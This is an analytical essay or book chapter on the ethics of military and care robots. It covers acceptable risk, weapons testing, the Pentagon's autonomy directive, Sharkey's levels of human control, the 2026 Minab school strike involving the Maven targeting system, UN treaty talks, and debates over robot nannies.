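They also considered three standards for deciding when a risk is unacceptable. The first leaves the decision to each individual. They rejected it because civilians do not choose the risk and people's aversion to risk varies so much. The second relies on what a fair and informed member of the relevant community would think. The third requires objective evidence or expert testimony, and they thought it was the only plausible standard for military robots. They wrote that people are often psychologically ill-equipped to estimate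 such risks.

Evidence can improve on a guess about how often a robot will shoot the wrong person, but it can't settle whether 1 wrongful shot in 1,000 encounters is acceptable. Comparing the robot with soldiers answers that question only for someone who already believes it is acceptable for a machine to be as dangerous as a soldier. Whether it is acceptable is a moral judgement, and a fair and informed member of the community is a reasonable person to ask.

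### What people told Arkin's survey

Lin and colleagues suggested surveying Americans about acceptable risk. Arkin's laboratory had already done something similar in 2007, in the online survey in which most people would let a robot refuse an unethical order. Moshkina and Arkin reported 430 usable replies in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. They asked whether it was acceptable to use a soldier, a robot under a soldier's control or an autonomous robot in six roles, such as guarding prisoners. They then asked whether each could take human life, within the laws of war, in open warfare and in covert operations.

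On average across the six roles, 85% of respondents accepted a soldier, 73% a controlled robot and 51% an autonomous one. When they were asked about taking life, acceptance fell to 68%, 56% and 33%. The table gives the answers about autonomous robots. The groups overlap because some people had more than one kind of experience.

| Group | People | Accept it in military roles | Accept it taking life | Want higher ethical standards than for soldiers |
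|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 430 | 51% | 33% | 66% |
| Robotics researchers | 234 | 53% | 31% | 67% |
| Military experience | 127 | 55% | 44% | 58% |
| Policymaking experience | 69 | 62% | 45% | 62% |
| General public | 116 | 43% | 25% | 70% |

The last column shows a problem with using human soldiers as the baseline. Two-thirds of the respondents wanted to hold robots to higher standards than soldiers, 32% to the same standards and only 2% to lower ones. The question was about ethical standards in general, so some may have meant stricter rules rather than fewer mistakes. Still, most of them would probably not have been satisfied by a government's assurance that its robot was no worse than a soldier.

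Their answers also depended heavily on the job. Most (85%) accepted an autonomous robot for reconnaissance, but only 30% accepted one for crowd control, where it would face civilians. Arkin hoped robots would save civilian lives, and 53% saw this as a significant benefit, but more (67%) saw the risk to civilian lives as a significant concern. And 69% thought robots would make wars easier to start.

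Moshkina and Arkin recruited survey respondents through robotics newsletters and conferences, online discussion groups and articles in magazines such as *The Economist*. Of those who answered, 89% were men and 86% had a positive attitude towards robots. The researchers also emailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 replied. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged that the sample did not represent the wider population, and did a full statistical analysis only for the roboticists, whom they had reached more thoroughly. Within that group, they found that people raised in the United States were more willing than those raised elsewhere to use soldiers or robots of any kind.

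Another 87 people began the survey but didn't complete enough of it. Of these, 43% stopped at the questions about where to use soldiers and lethal robots, and Moshkina and Arkin attributed this to discomfort with the subject. The survey probably overstated how many people would accept such robots, because it attracted enthusiasts and lost some people who were uneasy. Even so, support for letting an autonomous robot kill was low. The answers are almost twenty years old, and people who have since grown used to AI may have become either more trusting or less trusting.

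### The first-generation problem

Relying on objective evidence creates what Lin and colleagues called the first-generation problem. The risks of a new robot may become known only after it has hurt its first users or bystanders. Software companies accept that customers will find some faults, since an update can usually fix them, but the first sign of a fault in an armed robot may be a death. Lin and colleagues pointed out that an off switch does not solve the problem, because a remote operator will use it only after something has gone wrong.

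They warned that it would be naive to expect no more accidents like the one that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007. On 12 October, at an army training centre in the Northern Cape, a twin-barrelled 35mm anti-aircraft gun swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds. It also wounded 15 soldiers. ITWeb, a South African technology site, reported soon afterwards that the army was investigating whether a software glitch was responsible.

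The army's board of inquiry and the police found that software was not at fault, Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* in January 2008. A mechanical part connecting the gun's hand controls to its traverse gearbox had broken. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the South African army had put its 48 guns of this type into service in 1991, and that the board found sheared pins in ten of them. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

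The accident is therefore a poor example of a first-generation problem. The guns were 16 years old, and somebody already knew that the pins could fail. Trials in 1991 might have revealed nothing, because the pins were new. Inspections would have been more useful. If ten of the 48 guns already had sheared pins, opening up ten guns at random would have given about a 93% chance of finding a sheared pin.

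Richard Young, a defence technology expert, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops had apparently not been in place. These safety devices keep a gun from swinging outside a set arc and cut its power if it starts to. An end-stop works whether a pin or a program causes the fault, so it protects soldiers even from faults that nobody has foreseen. The board recommended redesigning the guns for safer handling and retesting them before the army accepted them again.

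### Testing away from people

For faults that really are new, Lin and colleagues proposed testing robots, starting in artificial environments without people. A robot would have to pass increasingly difficult and realistic tests before it met civilians. A checkpoint robot, for example, could start with dummies in remote-controlled cars and later, with its gun unloaded, face actors. If a robot failed the tests, using it might be immoral.

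They also suggested that armies first use combat robots in "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled, and treat these areas as a training ground. This might limit the harm, but it is a bad test. A robot that fired at everyone would do very well in a place where nearly everyone is an enemy. The civilians who remain are also likely to be those too old, ill or frightened to leave.

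How many tests would be enough? Suppose an army wants 95% confidence that a robot wrongly fires in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with civilians. If its true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would get through *n* independent trials without an error with probability 0.999ⁿ. The army needs enough trials to make this probability no more than 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

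The robot therefore has to complete about 3,000 trials without an error. If it makes one error, the army needs about 4,700 trials in all, and if it makes two, about 6,300. A good robot may well fail the 3,000-trial test. One that errs once in 2,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

Even 1 in 1,000 is a high error rate at a checkpoint like the one described earlier, which 2,000 civilian cars pass every day. To show that the robot would wrongly attack no more than one car a year, the army would need about 2.2 million trials without an error. No army will stage that many trials with real cars, so most of the testing has to happen in a simulator.

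Simulated trials are easy to run, but they may not be independent. Suppose engineers build 30 scenes by hand and make 100 versions of each by changing the colour of the car and the time of day. If the robot treats all the versions of a scene alike, the 3,000 trials count as only 30 independent ones. Thirty trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 10%.

A simulator also contains only what somebody put into it. If every simulated driver slows down at a warning light, no number of runs will show how the robot responds to a driver whose brakes have failed. Engineers also tend to correct the robot after a failure and rerun the same scenes. It may then pass because they have fitted it to those scenes, and still fail in new ones.

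Simulation is still useful for finding faults. A realistic failure in a simulator is good evidence of a fault, but even a thousand successes are weak evidence that there are no others. For the final count, an army could put the robot at real checkpoints with its weapon disconnected and record when it would have fired, while soldiers made the actual decisions. This would test the robot on thousands of real drivers without endangering them, but it wouldn't show how people behave when they know the robot is armed.

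### An enemy who studies the robot

Enemies, unlike ordinary drivers, change their behaviour to defeat the test. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons promised thorough testing. In *Noel Sharkey on drones and the threat of autonomous weapons*, Sharkey responded by asking how anyone could fully test a system against "adaptive, unpredictable enemies". The directive listed possible causes of failure, including coding errors, cyberattacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, and Sharkey wondered how researchers could minimise the risk of a situation nobody had anticipated.

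A robot's error rate applies to particular circumstances, and the enemy can change them. If a robot never fires at ambulances, fighters may start travelling in ambulances. The enemy may also send civilians towards the robot in whatever way makes it fire, to use their deaths as propaganda. Soldiers face such tricks too, but they can warn one another after the first one. If the army has frozen the robot's software, the same trick will work at every checkpoint until somebody changes the software, and then the old test results will no longer fully apply.

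An army can hire people to try to deceive the robot before the enemy does. This would find many weaknesses, though probably not all, since an enemy has more time and more to lose. Sharkey also worries that autonomous weapons from opposing armies may interact in ways that neither side foresaw. Hiring people to deceive the robot would help much less with this, because neither army can test its robot against software that the other keeps secret.

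Sharkey sets too high a standard with the word "fully", because nobody fully tests a soldier either. Lin and colleagues also admitted that tests would miss faults. They wrote that a battlefield is more complex than a test site, that a robot's program may contain millions of lines of code, and that users keep finding errors in commercial software after its release. They still thought testing could give an army rational confidence that a robot would make fewer mistakes than people in similar situations.

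A robot with undiscovered faults may still do better than soldiers. But Lin and colleagues went further and expected testing to relieve most of the main concerns about risk. The tests would then have to resemble the fighting closely, and an intelligent enemy will try to make the fighting different from the tests.

### The Pentagon's rules

American policy requires the kind of testing that Sharkey doubted anyone could do. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a revision of the directive he criticised, says testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop, or ask an operator for more input. Once the weapon is in use, officials must watch for changes to it or its surroundings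 that call for more tests.

This last requirement is a good one because test results can go out of date. But "sufficient confidence" could mean 300 trials or 3,000. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the choice of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Unless the department publishes those thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how its standard compares with the performance of soldiers.

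The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military uses them. They must review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. Some weapons are exempt, such as those that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. This exemption is reasonable because these weapons attack objects and must act quickly.

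It is less clear how much the review has accomplished, since a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of it in cases of "urgent military need", when an army will be most tempted to use a weapon it has barely tested.

The 2023 directive was still the latest version in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacked specific testing protocols for AI, but that some Democrats in Congress feared the update would weaken safety rules. Yearly reviews make sense because the software changes so fast, provided the testers can keep up.

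Meanwhile, the Pentagon was trying to approve counter-drone weapons faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo for this purpose on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials must reuse test results from other parts of the government, and can give interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk.

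Delay can be harmful, since an enemy drone may kill people while a better defence is held up by paperwork. Reusing test results is also sensible if the conditions are the same. But a trial in an empty desert is weak evidence about a weapon that will fire over a town, where shots that miss the drone could fall on people.

Congress may write some of the testing rules into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that it would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make it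 very hard to run thousands of realistic trials. The House and the Senate have separate versions of the defence bill, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that a final version is being negotiated.

The Senate draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This is an inexpensive way to learn from accidents, including those in which nobody dies. If the makers and owners of the South African gun had shared such a record, the army might have checked the gun's pins before October 2007.

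## Keeping people in control of weapons

Even a well-tested weapon will sometimes choose the wrong target, and a person who checks its choice may catch the mistake before anyone dies. Engineers call it supervisory control when a person oversees a machine's decisions and can approve or stop them. Governments often promise this by saying that a human will stay "in the loop". *Losing control of our humanity*, an article from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, points out that the phrase could mean as little as pressing a button to start an attack, or programming the weapon for its mission.

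### Five levels of control

Sharkey wanted governments to say exactly what the person does. From 2014 he adapted a scale that researchers had developed for the supervision of other machines. In *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016), he proposed describing weapons by their level of human control, instead of calling them autonomous or semi-autonomous, to make it clearer who was responsible for an attack. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), a short paper for government experts at the United Nations, gives his verdict on each level.

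| Level | What the person and the program do | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable only if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program picks a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program picks a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it in time | Unacceptable |
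| 5 | A program picks a target and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable |

Level 1 requires the operator to know what is happening around the target when the attack begins, and to notice anything that has changed since it was planned. The operator also needs time to consider whether the attack is necessary and who else it might hurt, and a way to call it off quickly.

Sharkey rejects level 3, where a person approves every attack, on psychological grounds. Following Daniel Kahneman, he distinguishes fast, automatic thinking, which is good enough for riding a bicycle, from slow, deliberate thinking, which takes attention and breaks down under stress. An operator in a hurry relies on automatic thinking, which settles on one explanation and suppresses doubt. The operator may see farm workers loading muckrakes onto a truck and conclude that they are loading rifles, or may take a man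 firing a rifle for an enemy when a quick look around would have shown a wolf hunting the man's goats.

Automatic thinking also makes people inclined to accept a computer's suggestions without looking for evidence against them, which psychologists call automation bias. Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, who had people supervise Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight through a computer interface. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, people who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate.

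A veto is worse because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. He may be unsure, distracted or still reading the screen when the time runs out. The laws of war require treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but under a veto an operator who is still in doubt at the deadline has in effect allowed the attack.

The scale is useful for questioning an official who promises human control, but the level is only a rough guide to safety. An analyst with an hour and fresh photographs can judge a single suggested target better than one who has five minutes to choose from a list of fifty. Sharkey sees part of this problem and warns that people will tend to accept the top target on a ranked list. But the experiment he cites can't show that every approval system will fail. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to keep baggage screeners alert. An army could similarly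 put false targets into its lists during exercises and count how many its officers approved.

Outsiders would learn more from that count than from the level. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong, and a person must approve every attack. Officers who catch 90% of the errors would let 2 through, while hurried officers who catch 20% would let 16 through.

### Where existing weapons fall

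The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles, can find and evaluate a target, fire, and check the result by itself, according to a US Navy description that Arkin quotes. Sailors switch it on and can order it to stop. It is at level 4 if somebody is watching and has time to react, and at level 5 otherwise, though the difference is slight when a missile is a few seconds away.

Patriot, an American air defence system, can either wait for an operator's approval or fire unless an operator stops it, so its level of human control depends on how the crew sets it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were under attack. Sharkey, who dates both incidents to 2004, cites them as examples of the errors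 that come from having to veto an attack quickly.

The software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System for the US military. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons for them. Officers then decide what to attack, and Maven cannot fire anything itself. On paper this is level 2, or level 3 when an officer receives one target to approve, so people have much more control over a strike planned with Maven than over a burst from the Phalanx.

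Small drones are closer to the bottom of the scale. Activists say drones have already struck targets independently in some conflicts, though CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that such drones are not yet widely used. One reason may be that they still miss many targets. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

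Sharkey's verdicts would rule out both the Phalanx in its automatic mode and a drone that hunts people. Ruling out the Phalanx is hard to justify on the psychology alone, since nobody can deliberate about a missile that will arrive in five seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) used a slightly modified version of his scale more flexibly. They proposed "if-then" rules, in which the level of control that the law requires depends on the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it performs its tasks. Such a rule could let a warship's gun fire by itself at missiles over open sea but require a person to deliberate about every attack in a town. Governments would find it difficult to agree on the rules, because each would want exceptions for the weapons it already owns.

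### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility when the article appeared in September. The article's account of the causes comes largely from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

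These officials described a series of failures that began years before the war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026.

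The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Officers had chosen many of the targets beforehand, so nobody had to approve them at quite that pace. But with Maven, staff preparing for an operation could do in several minutes much of the work that had once taken hours, listing proposed targets and assessing how they fitted the operation's aims. Somebody entered the school into the system under its old label, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

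Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, so most of the specialists who might have looked for signs of civilians were gone. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school.

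The cut could make reviews take much longer. At a rough half hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is a little over a week of work for ten people but about three months for one. The officials said that planners had also decided not to involve the team, so the cut is not the whole explanation. It is also unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

Palantir denied that it was to blame. A spokesperson said that the company wasn't responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that Palantir could have built the check that some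 officers thought they already had, though it doesn't show that the old version malfunctioned. Software that meets its contract can still be dangerous if its users believe it does more.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. According to Military Times, Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether a person had verified the target. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings, so the public does not know who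 approved the school as a target, how long that person looked at it or what was on the screen.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that United Nations investigators, without waiting for those answers, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. They concluded that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

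### What a person's approval is worth

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack. That may be true, but it did not protect the children in Minab. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people assign, so the weapon that hit the school was not autonomous by the usual definition, and a treaty that banned only autonomous weapons would not have applied to it.

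Automation bias is plausibly part of the explanation, since the officials said some staff relied too heavily on Maven. But slower approval might not have been enough, because an officer who spent an hour reading the database entry would still have seen the wrong label. The officer needed evidence from another source, such as a recent satellite image or the school's website. Better object recognition would not have solved the problem either, because the software could have recognised the building perfectly and still had the wrong record of its use.

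People also make such mistakes when they have plenty of time. In August 2021, American forces followed a car in Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike killed ten civilians. They had interpreted one innocent act after another as preparation of a bomb. This fits Sharkey's description of how people look for confirmation, but it weakens the case for his remedy, because people can deliberate for a long time without trying to prove themselves wrong.

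Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI could speed up these errors if it only copied what armies already do. An army could reduce the danger by assigning a reviewer to argue that each target is civilian, using sources the planners did not use, and letting the reviewer delay the strike. This would be too slow for troops under fire, but it would cause little delay for a building that has stood in the same place for years, since the reviewer could do the work before the war began.

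AI could do some of that work. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Maven's new functions can help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more publicly available information to its reviews. Software could compare thousands of targets with recent images and local websites much faster than one overworked specialist. This use is close to Arkin's hope that machines would protect civilians from human error, and it doesn't require a robot that decides to kill. But Lewis said that armed forces rarely ask for such features, and Maven still cannot correct the main intelligence database by itself.

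The speed of the campaign also achieved less than its planners hoped. O'Connor reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thought leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, an extra week of checking would have hurt the campaign much less than it seemed in February.

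### A ban or a moratorium

Sharkey has campaigned for a treaty for most of the field's history. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Asaro, Sparrow and the physicist Jürgen Altmann. In its first statement, the committee called for talks on limiting military robots, including a possible ban on armed autonomous ones, and declared that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people. Sauer records in *Stepping back from the brink* that ICRAC later helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

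ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* proposes building a treaty around the sentence "machines shall not decide to kill", because almost everyone finds the idea of them doing so abhorrent. The sentence is easy to remember and hard to oppose in public. But after Minab it looks incomplete, since a government could obey it by having an officer approve a long list he has barely read. A treaty would have to define what counts as a person's decision, and Sharkey's conditions for level 1 are a reasonable starting point.

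Arkin opposed an immediate ban on autonomous weapons in his 2013 paper on the plight of noncombatants. He called it premature because research might show that robots protect civilians better than soldiers do. He also thought it would be unenforceable, citing Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139 and the autonomous weapons that armies already had, such as Patriot and the Phalanx. He preferred to control how armies used the weapons, and thought the existing laws of war appeared adequate for this. Yet he supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, and wrote that he was "not averse" to an outright ban.

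These positions are partly compatible, since both call for restricting the weapons. Arkin objected that the weapons did not yet work well enough, so he wanted a restriction that could end when they did. Sharkey thinks people should keep making the decision even if the machines improve, which calls for a permanent rule.

Arkin's point about enforcement, however, is a serious difficulty, and it counts against a moratorium as much as against a ban. The only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be software, so an inspector could not tell them apart on a runway. Governments could require each weapon to keep a secure record of who approved each attack, but a government that meant to cheat could turn off the recording. Even so, an imperfect ban can discourage companies from selling a weapon and officers from ordering its use.

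Governments can also ban a weapon before it is common, as they did in 1995 with lasers designed to blind people. This precedent, popular with campaigners, is weaker than it looks because armies had little need for blinding lasers. An autonomous drone is far harder to give up because it can keep attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

In 2019 Arkin worked on *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* with Stuart Russell, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, and other experts who disagreed about them. They accepted that AI might improve compliance with the laws of war, and recommended a temporary moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions. This was a sensible compromise because it met Arkin's objection about existing systems, since the Phalanx and Patriot are meant for use against missiles and aircraft, and concentrated on the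 weapons that worry Sharkey most. It left open what should happen when the moratorium ended.

Lin has been less committed than either of them. In his 2015 evidence to the United Nations, he stopped short of supporting a ban on grounds of human dignity. In 2008 he, Bekey and Abney had warned that the United States would be at a disadvantage if it alone gave up military robots.

The same worry can be a reason for a treaty. Two rivals may both be safer if neither has autonomous weapons, but each will keep them if it fears being the only one without them. An agreement that includes a way to check compliance can remove part of that fear. The warning from 2008 also applies much less to a smaller step that one country can take by itself, which is to keep its robots but require a person to approve each attack on people. A delay of a few seconds might lose a fight between drones, but the enemy gains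 very little if officers take another day to check a building before attacking it.

### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), the countries that had most notably used this rule to stop negotiations on a binding treaty were India, Israel, Russia and the United States. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and 15 countries abstained.

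UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, as KPBS's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026) reports.

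Early on Saturday 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to draw up international rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group may also recommend whether the rules should be legally binding, which the conference itself did not decide. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because after more than a decade of talks, governments have agreed to draw up rules but not to be bound by them.

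The experts must also decide what to ban. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict all others. Under such a treaty, a navy could probably keep the Phalanx for use against missiles. Human Rights Watch also wants every autonomous weapon that remains legal to operate under "meaningful human control". That requirement could do a great deal of good or almost none, depending on whether the treaty says how much time and information the person must have. Even a strong definition wouldn't cover a strike like the one on Minab unless the rules also applied to software that proposes targets for ordinary missiles.

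If the experts recommend a binding treaty, one government can still block it in Geneva. Its supporters could then negotiate elsewhere, as governments did with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind some of the countries most likely to build them. It could still discourage other countries from buying them, which matters because these weapons may spread easily. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or make some autonomous weapons.

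### What American policy allows

American policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase Saxon (2014) used in the subtitle of *A human touch*. The Congressional Research Service has explained that people can exercise this judgement without manually controlling the weapon, through broader decisions about when, where and how to use it. A level 5 weapon could therefore comply if a commander chose the area and time carefully and the weapon passed the required reviews.

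The word "appropriate" gives the Pentagon useful flexibility, because the Phalanx needs different control from a drone over a city. The word also lets officials reduce the person's role without changing the policy. The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was an opportunity to set minimum requirements for each kind of target, such as a recent image of any building on the list and a reviewer who has not relied on the same database.

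The directive covers weapon systems, so it is poorly suited to software like Maven, which proposes targets but doesn't fire on them. Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, and in March Cooper praised AI tools for helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. Since Minab, Central Command has strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike. Some defence officials still fear that wrong or outdated intelligence will cause another deadly mistake.

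## Care robots for children, older people and patients

In a European Commission survey in 2012, 60% of people wanted to ban robots from the care of children, older people and the disabled, while 7% wanted to ban them from military use. The respondents may have been thinking of bomb-disposal robots when asked about military use, and of older people left alone when asked about care. Still, an armed robot can usually make itself safe by doing nothing, but a care robot sometimes can't. The harm that most worried Noel and Amanda Sharkey would also build up over months, rather than result from a single accident that someone could investigate.

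### Robot nannies

*The crying shame of robot nannies* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010) examined childcare robots that companies in Japan and South Korea were developing or already selling. One of them, NEC's PaPeRo, sent pictures of the child to a parent's phone, and told jokes or danced when it could not keep up a conversation. The Sharkeys worried about robots that might look after children under about five for much of the day. They did not object to robots as toys, in classrooms or in therapy.

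There is good evidence that children treat robots as more than objects. In one experiment, preschoolers played with a stuffed dog and with AIBO, the robot dog that Arkin had helped Sony develop. The children described the two in similar terms, but they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. In another experiment, researchers put Sony's humanoid QRIO in a day-care centre for five months, and toddlers hugged it and looked after it. Sixty older children met two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When one robot failed to answer, the children decided it was deaf, shy or asleep. They kept treating the robots as possible friends even after the researchers showed them the machinery.

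Other studies supported the claim that children need responsive care. Children aged three to five with an attentive childminder had about the same level of a stress hormone as children at home with their mothers. The level was higher in groups where each child got less attention.

None of these studies tested a robot as a carer, and it would be unethical to raise children with robots to see what happened. Sharkey had already acknowledged in *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* in 2008 that nobody knew what long exposure would do to an infant. The Sharkeys therefore argued by analogy that robot care could harm children. Children in Romanian orphanages, who had very little human care, fell far behind intellectually. In the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow raised baby monkeys with dummy mothers. The monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy even when a wire one fed them, but they grew up rocking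 themselves and behaving abnormally with other monkeys. The Sharkeys concluded that a robot would probably be better than nobody, but that it should not be a child's main carer.

These analogies support that conclusion well, but they are much weaker evidence about a child who spends two hours a day with a robot and the evening with her parents, an arrangement the Sharkeys themselves thought was probably no worse than television. The monkey research also suggests that the quality of the substitute matters, since the monkeys developed more normally when researchers hung the cloth mother from the ceiling so that it swung. A robot that talks and responds might do better still, but nobody knows by how much.

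The Sharkeys also argued that a robot could classify a child's expression without understanding its cause. A child who cries over a lost toy may really be upset because her parents had a row the night before. Modern AI models are much better at inferring such causes, but a robot could take the row into account only if it had been listening to the parents, and that would worsen the privacy problem.

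Sharkey and Sharkey did not object to all surveillance, since parents already use baby monitors. They pointed out that a child may confide in a robot because she thinks it is her friend. If she tells it that her father hits her, and it reports everything to her parents, it could put her in danger. A robot could also record her whole childhood, and somebody would have to decide who may watch the recordings and whether she may later destroy them.

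They were also uneasy about letting robots restrain people. Few people would object if a robot stopped a child from running into traffic, but the same robot might take away her doughnuts to prevent obesity. Even with sensible rules, the robot would often make mistakes. Suppose a toddler does one dangerous thing a day and 500 harmless things that look similar, such as climbing onto a low step. A robot that classified 98% of each kind correctly would stop nearly all the dangerous acts, but also about ten harmless ones every day. It would do better to call a parent first and use force only when there is no time to wait.

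A safer robot could weaken the law's protection of children. The Sharkeys described a British couple who received two-year sentences for leaving their 16-month-old alone for up to three hours at a time while they worked, although the child was not physically harmed. If a robot had been guarding the child and could have called the parents home within minutes, neglect would have been much harder to prove. Emotional harm would be even harder to prove, since a company's lawyers could blame the child's genes or the parents.

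### The replies to the Sharkeys

*Interaction Studies* printed the paper with a set of commentaries in volume 11, issue 2 (2010). Nearly all the commentators agreed that robots should not raise children by themselves, but several thought this was unlikely to happen or that the Sharkeys had exaggerated the danger.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, argued in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage* that no company would want to be liable for harming a child. Manufacturers would therefore undersell their robots as toys or monitors, and parents would use them much as they use television. She worried instead that some children might come to prefer robots because they are more predictable than people, and bond less with their parents and friends. She suggested studying people who already preferred computer opponents to human ones in online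 games. She also thought a robot might give some children comfort and stability.

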